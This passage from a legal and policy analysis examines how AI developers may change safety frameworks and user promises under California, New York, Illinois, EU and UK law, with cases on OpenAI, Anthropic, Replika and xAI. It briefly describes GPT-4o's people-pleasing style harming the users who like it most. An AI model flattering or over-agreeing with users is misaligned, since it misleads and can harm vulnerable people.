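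In June 2026, xAI dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty without explanation. If the document it revised was its SB 53 framework and the change was material, the law required xAI to publish a justification within 30 days. xAI may not have broken the law, for example if it has a separate SB 53 framework that it left unchanged.

### New York and Illinois

New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025, then replaced the text with one modelled closely on California's law. The governor signed the new version on 27 March 2026, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026). Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* gives its effective date as 1 January 2027.

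California and New York use nearly identical wording in their rules on following a framework, changing it and making statements about it. But California requires developers to describe how they "approach" each subject, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" it, which may matter for rollbacks. A developer that replaced two pages on outside testing with "we consult third parties where appropriate" would find it harder to comply in New York.

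The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can seek them. The act creates no private right of action, but it leaves rights under other laws intact.

The act does not set a minimum level of safety for frameworks. A bill, LegiList's *S 10456* (2026), would set one by having an office in the state's financial regulator write standards to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". It was in a Senate committee in May 2026. If it passed, those standards would limit how far a developer could weaken its framework, regardless of the developer's own judgement.

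Illinois went further by requiring audits. Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a software distributor. The law takes effect in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the framework and audit duties begin a year later. The firm thinks the three state laws already amount to a national standard in practice, since developers release the same models everywhere.

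From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor sees unredacted documents, reports whether the developer has substantially complied, and describes any material deviations. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the findings. The developer must publish the report, with permitted redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The act is otherwise much like New York's, with the same maximum penalties, enforcement by the attorney general alone, and no private right of action.

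An audit should catch a developer that quietly stops following its safety framework, but it would do much less about one that weakens the framework first. Gallagher makes this objection using the example of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which defines tiers of risk but, in Gallagher's account, attaches no binding safeguards to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied, because the framework contains few requirements to violate.

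A developer may be able to get around all three laws by keeping strong commitments in a voluntary policy and weaker ones in the legal document. California defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and many voluntary policies fit that description. An attorney general could argue that the developer has to follow those too. The developer would reply that the statute requires only "a" framework covering the ten subjects, and that it has published one. I think the developer's reading fits the text better, although that result is odd for a law meant to hold companies to their safety promises.

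### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers them a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories commit to implementing their frameworks and keeping them up to date. Each update must include a version number, a date and a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed. Requiring developers to describe how the framework changed is an improvement on the American laws, which require only a reason, but it doesn't clearly require them to list every commitment they have altered. Signatories must also give the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, unredacted access to the new version within five business days of confirming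 it.

The AI Office sees more than the public does. Signatories need to publish only a summary of the framework and its updates, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so European users may never see the changelog.

The code restricts the content of revisions more than the state laws do. Frameworks must remain at least "state of the art", and signatories may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable against criteria they set in advance. Signatories must also assess four named risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI, a signatory, therefore has to assess large-scale manipulation, even though it dropped persuasion from its own framework three months before the code appeared.

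The "state of the art" requirement becomes weaker if the leading developers all lower their standards together. But the AI Office does not have to accept a developer's view of what is enough. The AI Act lets the Commission require further safeguards or restrict a model's availability. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

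A developer that left the code would still have to comply with the act and show by other means that it was managing the risks. Ordinary users have no right under the code to sue, though businesses that build products on a model can complain to the AI Office that its developer has broken the act.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
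| After a material change | New text and justification within 30 days | Same as California | Same as California | Changelog with every update; full text to the AI Office in five business days |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year | Not required, but the AI Office can evaluate models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million under the AI Act |
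| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | AI Office |

### A weaker rule, lawfully adopted

Suppose a developer that has signed the EU code follows Meta in replacing "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models. It makes the change and publishes the new framework on 1 March 2028, when all four sets of rules will apply. The framework includes a paragraph explaining that the developer's safeguards have improved. The developer releases a high-risk model the next day.

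If the explanation is honest, California has little ground to object. The developer published the new text and its reasons 30 days before they were due, and it followed the framework in force when it released the model. The result would be the same under the New York and Illinois laws. The Illinois auditor could recommend better procedures but would have to test the release against the new rule. Anyone who subscribed because of "Do not release" had one day's warning and has no claim under any of the three laws.

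Timing matters if the developer publishes the change after releasing the model. Suppose it adopts the new rule internally on 1 March, releases the model on 10 March and publishes the change on 30 March. On the day of the release, its website still carried the old promise. On a strict reading, the developer must comply with its published framework, so the release broke the law. The developer would answer that a 30-day period for publishing a modification makes sense only if the modification can take effect before it is published. The strict reading fits the purpose of the laws much better, but their wording gives the developer a decent argument.

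The developer would still have to be careful about what it wrote on 10 March, because all three laws require a report with each new frontier model that summarises the risk assessments and the steps taken under the framework. A report that let readers believe the old rule was still in force could be misleading, even if the delay in publishing was lawful.

In the EU, the AI Office would have the new text by 8 March, two days before the slower developer's release. It could ask why a model that was too dangerous to release in February is acceptable in March, and demand more safeguards if the answer was poor. Of the four regimes, only the EU's clearly lets a regulator object to the weaker rule itself. It is unclear whether the AI Office would act within two days.

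Congress could also override the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law, and Gallagher notes that the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing federal requirements for safety frameworks in their place.

### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

A developer can't change an agreement with a regulator on its own, as it can its safety framework. OpenAI made such agreements in October 2025, when it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Because a charity controlled OpenAI, the company needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who police the use of charitable assets, not to oppose the plan. California set its conditions in a memorandum of understanding and Delaware in a statement of no objection.

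Under these conditions, the charity keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests. The charity's Safety and Security Committee can order safeguards for a model or stop its release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow the release.

If OpenAI loosened a threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the change would not bind the committee, which could still hold the model back. This safeguard depends on the committee's willingness to use that power. Its members come from the charity's board, which at the time of the restructuring consisted almost entirely of people who also sat on the company's board. The conditions call for a little more separation between the two boards.

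If OpenAI broke the conditions, either attorney general could presumably take it to court, but its users probably could not. In *Martinez v. Socoma* (1974), companies had promised the federal government that they would create jobs for unemployed people in East Los Angeles in return for public money. Residents sued, alleging that the companies had not done so. The Supreme Court of California held that the residents could not enforce the promise, because the government had not intended the contract to give them a right to compensation. OpenAI's users would face the same difficulty, and they are a much less defined group than the residents were.

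The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no comparable enforcer. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

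OpenAI would violate conditions it agreed to with two states if it abolished its Safety and Security Committee. The government would have no grounds to sue if the company dismissed the auditor it had promised in the accord, but an attorney general might have a consumer-law case if it kept telling customers that an outside auditor was checking its work.

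## How a developer can change a promise properly

The frontier-AI statutes would let a developer weaken a safety rule on 1 March and release a model under the new rule the next day. A developer that wanted to treat its existing users fairly would do more, and EU law already requires much of this for consumer services. The developer could follow six steps.

| Step | What it costs the developer | What goes wrong without it |
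|---|---|---|
| State the reason | It has to admit a commercial motive if that is the real one | Users can't tell whether the developer learned something or is retreating |
| List each changed commitment, with the old and new wording | Drafting time, and a ready-made list for critics | Users read that a policy was "refined" and look no further |
| Give notice before the change | It keeps running the old safeguard during the notice period | Users discover the change after it has affected them |
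| Limit the change to future dealings | It has to record which terms cover which chats, and give up some data | The developer uses text that people wrote under a promise it has dropped |
| Offer a free exit or the old version | Refunds, or the expense of running two versions | People who paid in advance lose money by refusing |
| Provide a substitute protection | Building and testing it | Users go unprotected between the old safeguard and whatever follows |

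Refunds may cost less than developers fear. Suppose a million people paid $240 each on 1 January, the developer withdraws a safeguard on 1 July, and 2% of them leave. The developer would refund 20,000 people $120 each, or $2.4 million out of $240 million in subscriptions. If half the subscribers left, the refunds would come to $60 million, but a developer that expected this would know that the safeguard was a large part of what it was selling.

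The list of changed commitments takes almost no work to produce, but Zhu's figures on silent revisions show that developers often leave it out. A developer that publishes a frank list attracts headlines about everything it has weakened, and a rival that makes the same changes silently may avoid them. That disadvantage is a good reason to make the list compulsory.

### The EU rule on changing a digital service

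The fullest legal model is Article 19 of the EU's Digital Content Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2019/770 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). It covers digital services that a company supplies to consumers over a period of time, under contracts made since 1 January 2022. Chatbot subscriptions fit that description well. The company must keep the service up to standard throughout the contract, and it can make changes beyond that only under these conditions:

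- The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
- The consumer pays nothing extra.
- The company tells her about the change clearly.
- If the change harms her access to the service or her use of it in more than a minor way, the company tells her reasonably in advance, in a form she can keep, such as an email. It must describe the change, give the date, and explain her right to leave or to keep the old version.

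Under the Directive, a consumer who suffers more than minor harm from a change can end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. She loses this right if the company lets her keep the unchanged service at no extra cost and that service still meets the required standard.

Suppose the subscriber lives in Dublin, and her developer emails her on 1 June about changes that take effect on 1 July. If the changes cause her more than minor harm, she can leave until 31 July, and the developer must refund the unused part of her subscription within 14 days of her decision. She can also ask for a copy of much of what she created with the service. Leaving costs her nothing, whereas under Californian contract law she had to argue that the $120 she would lose by leaving made her continued use poor evidence of agreement.

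Companies can't avoid these rules through their terms, because terms that reduce consumers' protection don't bind them. Anthropic's US terms let it change the service at any time without notice. A clause like that would not meet Article 19, since it states no reason for changes and doesn't require notice.

The contract must state the valid reason for a change, so the developer has to identify it before the customer signs up. The examples in the Directive's preamble are adapting a service to a new technical environment, handling more users, and "other important operational reasons". "Our competitors have dropped this safeguard" would, if true, probably satisfy California's frontier-AI law, but it doesn't look much like an operational reason. Article 19 does not require the developer to repeat its reason in the notice, so a developer that follows all six steps would tell users more than the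 law requires.

It is less clear that removing a safeguard harms a consumer's "access to or use of" the service. The developer would point out that the subscriber can still send every message she could before. The subscriber would answer that quality is part of use, and that a chatbot that handles a crisis badly is less useful to someone in a crisis. A court would judge the harm objectively, against the main features normal for similar services, so her own attachment to the safeguard would count for little. Her argument is decent and gets stronger as more chatbots adopt similar protections.

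### Public statements under Article 8

The subscriber's hardest problem in California was that the crisis promise appeared only in a blog post. This is much less of an obstacle under Article 8 of the Directive. A digital service must have the qualities, including security, that are normal for its type and that a consumer can reasonably expect given the company's public statements, so she doesn't have to show that the post became part of her contract.

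The company can avoid responsibility for a statement by proving one of these things:

- It did not know about the statement and could not reasonably have known.
- It had corrected the statement, in a comparable way, before she signed up.
- The statement could not have influenced her decision.

A developer that announced a safeguard on its front page would need to correct the announcement somewhere about as prominent, not in a help article.

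Article 8 covers qualities that are normal for the type of service and that she can reasonably expect, so the developer could still argue that routing every crisis conversation to a special model has never been normal. OpenAI's 2025 announcement that it would send some sensitive conversations to a slower model weakens that argument, though one company's practice hardly settles what is normal. If the service falls short, the developer can rely on an exception only if it specifically told her about the shortfall when she signed up and she accepted it separately, for instance by ticking a box. A sentence in the general terms would not be enough.

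The Directive also puts the burden of proof on the company if a subscriber complains that the service fell below standard during her subscription. This matters for crisis routing because only the developer has the records that show which model answered her.

The Directive applies less clearly to the training promise, because a developer can start training on chats without changing the chatbot. According to the preamble, a company's contractual commitments about personal data can form part of the standard the service must meet. EU data protection law also applies and prevails if it conflicts with the Directive, so the developer would need to comply with it before reusing old chats.

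The Directive also covers free users who provide personal data, unless the company uses the data only to supply the service or to meet legal requirements. A free user is therefore covered if the developer trains its next model on her chats, but she may have no rights under Article 19 if it uses them only to answer her. Business customers are outside the Directive unless their country has chosen to extend it to them.

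### Unfair terms and the UK rules

A developer could try to satisfy Article 19 by writing a very broad reason into its terms, such as "to improve our services", but rules on unfair terms limit this. Ireland's *Consumer Rights Act 2022* (Irish Statute Book, 2022) lists as suspect any term that lets a company alter a contract on its own without a valid reason specified in the contract. A reason broad enough to cover any change arguably does not count as a specified reason.

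The UK has no equivalent of Article 19 because it left the EU before the Directive took effect. Under its *Consumer Rights Act 2015*, a company may reserve the right to modify digital content, but the modified version must still be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and consistent with the description the consumer was given. The company can freely add or improve features. It generally can't change what it told a customer about a main feature before she paid, unless she expressly agrees or that information included notice that the particular change might happen.

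The government department responsible for the Act considered it impractical to require consent to every update. Its explanatory notes mention the difficulty of contacting every customer and the many versions of a program that would be in circulation if some people refused. These objections are reasonable for bug fixes but much weaker for the removal of an advertised safeguard, which happens rarely and which the company can ask each user to accept on one screen.

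One uncertainty is that these rules cover "digital content", and a court might decide that an online chatbot is a service, which the Act treats separately. The rules on unfair terms apply either way. The Act's list of terms that may be unfair includes two that matter here:

- A term that lets the company alter the contract without a valid reason specified in it.
- A term that lets the company alter the characteristics of what it supplies without a valid reason.

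The Act makes an exception to the first item for contracts of indefinite length, if the company must give reasonable notice and the customer is free to leave. This may cover a monthly subscriber whose plan renews until she cancels, but it doesn't cover the woman who bought a fixed year. The exception doesn't apply to the second item, so both customers keep that protection.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces these rules, is stricter than the EU about what a free exit can justify. Its *Unfair contract terms* (2026) says a term that lets a company change what it supplies at will is unlikely to be fair, even if customers can cancel and get a refund. The CMA reasons that people should not generally have to choose between a product they did not agree to and no product at all. It suggests a clause promising not to significantly change what is supplied without the customer's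 agreement.

Users must also be able to leave without loss or serious inconvenience. In its advice on price rises, the CMA considers whether a customer would have to move digital content to another provider and how hard that would be. The same applies to a chatbot user with a year of stored memories, so a refund without an export of those memories might not give them a real way to leave.

A court could disagree with this guidance. But an unfair term does not bind the consumer, and the penalty can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover or £300,000, whichever is greater.

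### Anthropic's switch to training on chats

Anthropic's 2025 change to its data terms followed several of the steps. At the end of August it told users of its Free, Pro and Max plans that, if they allowed it, it would train on their chats and keep them for five years instead of 30 days. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to choose in a pop-up window. Anyone who had not chosen by then had to do so before using Claude again. The original deadline was 28 September, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

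Users who refused kept the service at the same price, with the 30-day period that Anthropic had introduced in an earlier update. This is better than a refund because users could keep the old terms without leaving. The change covered only new or resumed chats and did not affect business customers, whose contracts are separate.

When Anthropic asked users in 2025 to let it train on their chats, the training setting was on by default. Users who wanted to keep the old terms had to switch it off before clicking "Accept", according to ICAI's *Anthropic's Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* (2025), which also reported privacy advocates' concern about the changed default. Someone in a hurry could easily have agreed by accident. They could change the setting later, but that would not remove their chats from models Anthropic had already trained. A pop-up with two equal buttons and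 no preselected answer would have solved most of this, and Anthropic would have lost only the data of people who had not really decided to share it.

The announcement could also have stated the changed commitment more plainly. It opened with Anthropic "giving users the choice to allow their data to be used", which describes the new arrangement as an addition. Existing users would have learned more from seeing the old and new rules side by side, which is how Anthropic presented the change to the retention period. Readers could also easily miss that the five-year period covered any feedback users submitted on Claude's replies, even if they had refused training.

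### Replika's restored feature

Luka, which makes Replika, did much worse in February 2023. Italy's data protection regulator had ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data by 23 February or face a fine of up to €20 million, because the app did not verify ages or otherwise protect children and vulnerable people. Over the following days, users everywhere found that their chatbots changed the subject when conversations became sexual. *Why Replika chatbot stopped flirting with users* reports that Luka issued no statement to prepare them, and that confirmation came a week later through the administrator of a Facebook group. PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* also found no official communication about the change.

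Some Replika customers had paid for a full year. Vice noted that Replika's advertisements for yearly subscriptions had used explicit images, which it later stopped sending, as a key selling point, and that some users reported getting refunds. Under Article 8, those advertisements would have counted towards what European customers could reasonably expect.

In March, Luka restored the feature for anyone who had signed up before 1 February 2023 by letting them switch to the earlier version, as Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* reported. Eugenia Kuyda, the founder, acknowledged that the "abrupt change was incredibly hurtful" to many of them. Keeping old terms in force for people who joined under them is often called grandfathering, and lawyers call the result legacy terms.

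This was a sensible remedy for the broken expectation, but it did little about the regulator's worry. A sign-up date does not show a user's age, and a child who had joined in January could presumably have switched back along with everyone else. Luka would have needed an age check as well as a cut-off date. Legacy terms are usually safe when they preserve a protection, such as the subscriber's no-training promise, but when they preserve a risk, the developer has to consider who is still exposed to it.

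### OpenAI's notice before retiring GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. Altman then wrote on X that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever retired the model. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice.

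Fifteen days' notice seems poor against a promise of "plenty". OpenAI's best argument is that users really had six months. It says it restored the model partly because some subscribers needed more time to move uses such as coming up with creative ideas to another model, and they got that time. But users didn't know the end date until January, and people plan around dates. OpenAI evidently could have kept the model running longer for individuals too, because Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using GPT-4o inside custom assistants until 3 April, 64 days after the announcement, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026).

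OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). If the figure counts everyone who uses ChatGPT, it understates the model's popularity among the paying subscribers who could select it. A small share can also be a lot of people, since 0.1% of 100 million users is 100,000.

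Under Article 19, a European subscriber would have had until 15 March to cancel without charge if losing the model harmed her use of ChatGPT in more than a minor way. She might have struggled to prove such harm, because the newer models can do the same tasks and a court applying an objective test would give little weight to her preference for GPT-4o's manner. So the promise of notice was worth more to her than the statutory right, though it was made in a post on X and would be hard to enforce as a contract.

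### When legacy terms fail

Old terms can become unsafe to keep. The Decoder described GPT-4o as known for its people-pleasing style, which some users loved. If a model agrees with people too readily, the users who most want to keep it may include those it harms most, and a legacy option would keep it available to them. The EU rule handles this fairly well because the old version must still meet the Directive's standard, so a developer that kept a version it knew to be defective would still be liable for the defects.

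Keeping the old arrangement available to existing subscribers can become too expensive. Suppose the cautious model costs $60,000 a month to run, however few people use it. With 100,000 subscribers, that is 60 cents each. If all but 2,000 move to the new arrangement, the cost rises to $30 each, more than the $20 a month they pay. The developer could then reasonably end the option, provided it had announced an end date or a minimum number of users at the start. Otherwise, the remaining subscribers would face a second withdrawal, probably at short notice.

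The expense is partly technical, because someone has to fix security problems in the old version, test it whenever the surrounding software changes, and train support staff on both versions. The explanatory notes to the UK Act describe the same problem with ordinary software. Keeping the old terms for existing data is much cheaper, because the developer only has to label each chat with the terms under which the user wrote it and follow those terms.

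Some promises, such as one to pause training a dangerous model, can't be kept for only one group. Letting users leave doesn't help either, since a person who cancels her subscription is still exposed to the model's risks. The developer can still provide the reason, the list, notice before the change, and a substitute safeguard that outsiders can check. The state frontier-AI laws let developers publish a change up to 30 days after making it, so giving 60 days' warning would go beyond what any American statute requires. It would give regulators, staff and customers time to object while they could still influence the decision.

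### Urgent changes that strengthen safety

Advance notice would sometimes be dangerous. A developer that discovers a simple trick that makes its chatbot encourage self-harm should fix the flaw that day, rather than publish the trick 30 days before fixing it.

European law mostly allows for security fixes. The conditions in Article 19 apply only to changes beyond those needed to keep the service up to standard, and Article 8 requires the company to supply security updates. If a fix goes further and takes away something users valued, the company has to warn them "reasonably in advance", and what is reasonable surely depends on the danger. In the UK, the CMA thinks a term is more likely to be fair if it lets a company respond proportionately to a genuine security threat.

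A developer that has to act urgently can be excused for not giving advance notice, but rarely for staying silent afterwards. Luka had good reason to act quickly, since it faced a regulator's deadline and a serious concern about children. It could still have told its users on the same day what it had changed and why, and offered refunds to those who had paid for the year. Anthropic made a similar mistake in 2026 with Fable 5's hidden safeguards. A developer can announce that it has tightened a filter without explaining how to get around it.

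The exception is open to abuse, because a developer can describe nearly any change as an improvement in safety. Suppose the subscriber's developer finds that the cautious model has begun giving dangerous advice, and switches it off at once. This removes a promised safeguard but makes users safer that evening. The developer could protect users without using the emergency to drop the promise by treating the switch-off as temporary. It would tell users the same day, send crisis conversations to the next best model, and then follow the ordinary steps within a fixed period, say 30 days, if it decided not to restore the routing. If it instead used the emergency to drop the promise permanently, it would be skipping the notice for a change that was no longer urgent.

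### The 1 July notice, redrafted

The subscriber's developer withdrew both promises on 1 July. To do this properly, it should have emailed her a month earlier. The details below are invented, like the rest of her case.

> Today, 1 June, we are announcing that we will end two promises on 1 July. Both apply in full until then. Our blog promised that conversations about a personal crisis would always go to a more cautious model. From 1 July they will go to our general model, because the cautious model can't keep up with the number of people now using the service, and some people in a crisis have waited more than a minute for a reply. We have trained the general model to handle these conversations, and outside clinicians tested both models. The cautious model responded well in 90 of every 100 test conversations, for adults and for teenagers. The general model scored 94 for adults and 91 for teenagers.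 The clinicians' full report is on our website. Our terms also promised that we would never train on your chats. From 1 July we may train on the chats of people who agree to it, because real conversations help us build better models, which we sell. If you do nothing, the old promise continues until your subscription ends on 31 December. We will never train on chats you write before you agree, even if you reopen them later. If you cancel by 31 July, we will refund the unused part of your subscription within 14 days, which is $120 if you leave on 1 July. You can download your chats and saved memories first.

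The developer handles the two promises differently because one is easier to keep than the other. Leaving one user's chats out of training is easy, so she keeps the old terms without having to do anything. Running the cautious model for the few people who prefer it would be slow and expensive, so the developer gives her a tested replacement and lets her leave free of charge.

An honest reason can be unflattering. A marketing department would probably cut the words "which we sell", but without them the developer would be presenting a commercial decision as a favour to users.

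Many people would never open the email, so the developer should also show the same text inside the chatbot until each user has dismissed it, and ask again about training before the first chat of any renewed subscription. On 1 July it should add a dated correction at the top of the original blog post and change the sales page and app store description. It should also keep a public copy of the old terms, because those terms still cover the subscriber's January chats for as long as the developer stores them.

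## What an individual user can recover

The redrafted notice would have let the subscriber collect her $120 by cancelling. If her developer simply dropped both promises on 1 July, she would have to bring a claim. The terms she accepted in January affect where she can bring it, whether other subscribers can join her, and how much she can win.

### Arbitration clauses and class actions

Many companies require customers to take disputes to arbitration, a private hearing whose result courts rarely reopen. They often also ban class actions, in which one customer sues on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. The US Supreme Court largely approved this combination in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. The Court held that federal arbitration law overrode a California court rule against enforcing class-action bans in small consumer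 cases like this one.

OpenAI requires arbitration and bans class actions. A user can opt out by submitting a form within 30 days of creating her account, but for someone who signed up on 1 January, that period ended long before she had anything to complain about. She can also reject later changes to the arbitration terms, but the earlier terms then still apply. She can always take her own claim to small claims court, which in California hears individuals' claims for up to $12,500 and charges $30 to file one as small as hers.

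Anthropic's consumer terms have no arbitration clause or class-action ban. The table's details for Google come from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, and need some caution because its entries on Google do not all agree. The liability cap comes from its entry *Aggregate Liability Cap ($200)*. ConductAtlas found no arbitration clause in Google's general terms, but Google's separate terms for devices and subscriptions bought from the Google Store include an arbitration agreement.

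| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (general terms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where disputes go | Arbitration, after 60 days to settle informally | San Francisco courts | Santa Clara County courts |
| Class actions | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ways to avoid arbitration | 30-day opt-out, or small claims court | Not needed | Not needed |
| Most a user can recover | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees or $200, whichever is greater |

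SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has tried to arbitrate the claims of users who say that the leading developers broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow AI development (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). These users are complaining about too much caution. In November 2026, a judge refused to separate the company from the case (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

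A company can't enforce terms that the user never agreed to. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?* says very few companies consider this. In August 2026, a federal judge found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give users reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms, so a privacy lawsuit stayed in California even though the terms required users to sue in Texas (Kim 2026, *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*).

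If the subscriber successfully argues that she never agreed to the terms, she escapes the arbitration clause, the amendment clause and the liability cap. But she would also struggle to enforce the training promise, because it was in those terms.

### Showing that she saw the promise

A promise in the contract binds the developer whether or not the user read it. To win a claim that the developer misled her, she generally has to show that she saw the statement and that it affected what she did. A dated screenshot would help, as would a message to a friend explaining why she was switching chatbots.

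A user who leads a class action may not have to prove that every member relied on the false statement. The Supreme Court of California held in *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009) that, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, only the people leading the case must show reliance. This rule works well for a claim on a sales page that nearly every customer saw, but badly for a blog post about child safety that most subscribers never opened.

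The most useful recent ruling, on 6 November 2026, allowed a lawsuit over Anthropic's advertising of usage limits to proceed. Infobae's *Juez permitió seguir una demanda contra Anthropic por la publicidad* (2026) explains that Anthropic advertised its Max plans, at $100 and $200 a month, as giving 5 and 20 times more usage than its Pro plan. Two subscribers, Karl Kahn and Solomon Smith, allege that the multiples applied only to each five-hour session. By their calculation, the weekly limits for one model were only 3.5 and 6 times higher. *Kahn v Anthropic PBC Complaint* (2026) gives the dates in January and April when Kahn upgraded to each plan, a kind of record that helps to show reliance.

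Anthropic replied that customers would understand "more usage" to mean usage per session, as one of its help pages explained. Judge Alex Tse noted that the page was two links away from the main sales pages and that customers could subscribe without opening it. He found the advertising "plausibly misleading", according to Atkins's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* (2026).

Tse also let the contract claim continue. Anthropic's terms refer customers to the order process for the details of their subscription, so he thought the sales pages could be part of the contract. This considerably strengthens the subscriber's argument that the contract includes what her developer advertised at checkout.

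But Tse rejected a claim that Anthropic had acted unfairly by changing usage limits during a period customers had already paid for. The terms allowed such changes, and Max subscribers still got more weekly use than Pro subscribers. This weakens the subscriber's claim to crisis routing if her developer's terms are similar. Her best reply is that her developer removed a benefit entirely, while Anthropic only changed the size of one.

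A user's purpose in subscribing can also matter, because California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act protects people who buy for personal, family or household use. Tse let Smith, a computer science student, sue under the act because educational use is not commercial. He dismissed Kahn's claim under it because Kahn said only that he used Claude for coding tasks. NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing* reports that both men may amend their complaint. The ruling came early in the case, and Tse did not decide whether anyone had received less than Anthropic promised. No court seems to have ruled yet on a user's claim that a developer withdrew a safety promise.

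### Showing a loss

The subscriber may have lost something even if she never had a crisis. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the Supreme Court of California held that people who bought working locks wrongly labelled "Made in U.S.A." had lost money if they would not have bought them without the label. The subscriber could similarly say that she would have paid less, or nothing, for a chatbot without crisis routing.

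The loss from the training promise is harder to identify, because training on her chats doesn't take any money from her. In federal court, the developer would cite *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other security threats. The US Supreme Court let only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses claim damages for the false matches. Chats that never leave the developer's servers seem similar to the other 6,332 files.

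Users have still recovered substantial sums when companies' handling of data contradicted their statements. Facebook recorded logged-out members' visits to other websites, although its help pages suggested it would not. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit rejected the members' contract claim because those statements were not part of a binding agreement, but it allowed privacy claims to proceed. It also held that California law lets people claim profits a company made unjustly from their data, even if the data is worth no less to them. Facebook settled in 2022 for $90 million and agreed to delete the data.

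In September 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco awarded about $425 million against Google to some 98 million people who had switched off a setting called Web & App Activity. Google had kept collecting data about what they did in other companies' apps. The jury treated this as an invasion of privacy, so it did not have to find that anyone had lost money. The award comes to about $4.34 per person, and Google said it would appeal.

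Users have a stronger position in these cases when a company has broken its own statement, because companies usually argue in defense that users consented. Without a broken statement, claims about AI training can fail early. In October 2026 a judge dismissed claims that Google had broken California's wiretapping law by training AI on customers' calls to Home Depot, according to *Google Avoids Wiretap Claims Over AI Customer Service Calls* (Eslinger, 2026). The judge sent people who had called Verizon, Uber and Discover to arbitration.

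### Liability caps

OpenAI's cap would not limit what the subscriber could recover, since she paid $240 in the previous year and the unused part of her subscription is worth $120. Anthropic's cap could, because it counts only payments in the six months before the loss first arose, and she paid exactly six months before 1 July. If a court dated her loss from her first unprotected crisis conversation, on 20 July, her payment would no longer count and the cap would be $100, which is less than the unused part. Anthropic's terms also exclude liability for any change to its services.

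In 2025 the Supreme Court of California held that a company can't cap damages for wilful injury, although it can cap them for an ordinary breach of contract. A developer that knowingly trained on protected chats might therefore face a privacy claim for more than the cap in its terms. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act also voids any waiver of the rights it gives.

### Refund, lost value and reliance

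The simplest remedy is a refund of the $120. OpenAI promises to refund prepaid, unused services if it discontinues them, and Anthropic refunds the remaining time if it ends a subscription through no fault of the customer. Switching off a safeguard neither discontinues the service nor ends the subscription, so the subscriber would have to persuade a court that crisis routing was so important to the deal that losing it justified cancelling the rest.

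If she keeps using the chatbot, she can instead claim the difference in value between the service she paid for and the one she got. If the crisis promise accounted for 10% of the $240 annual price, it was worth $24 a year. She lost it for half a year, so her claim is $12.

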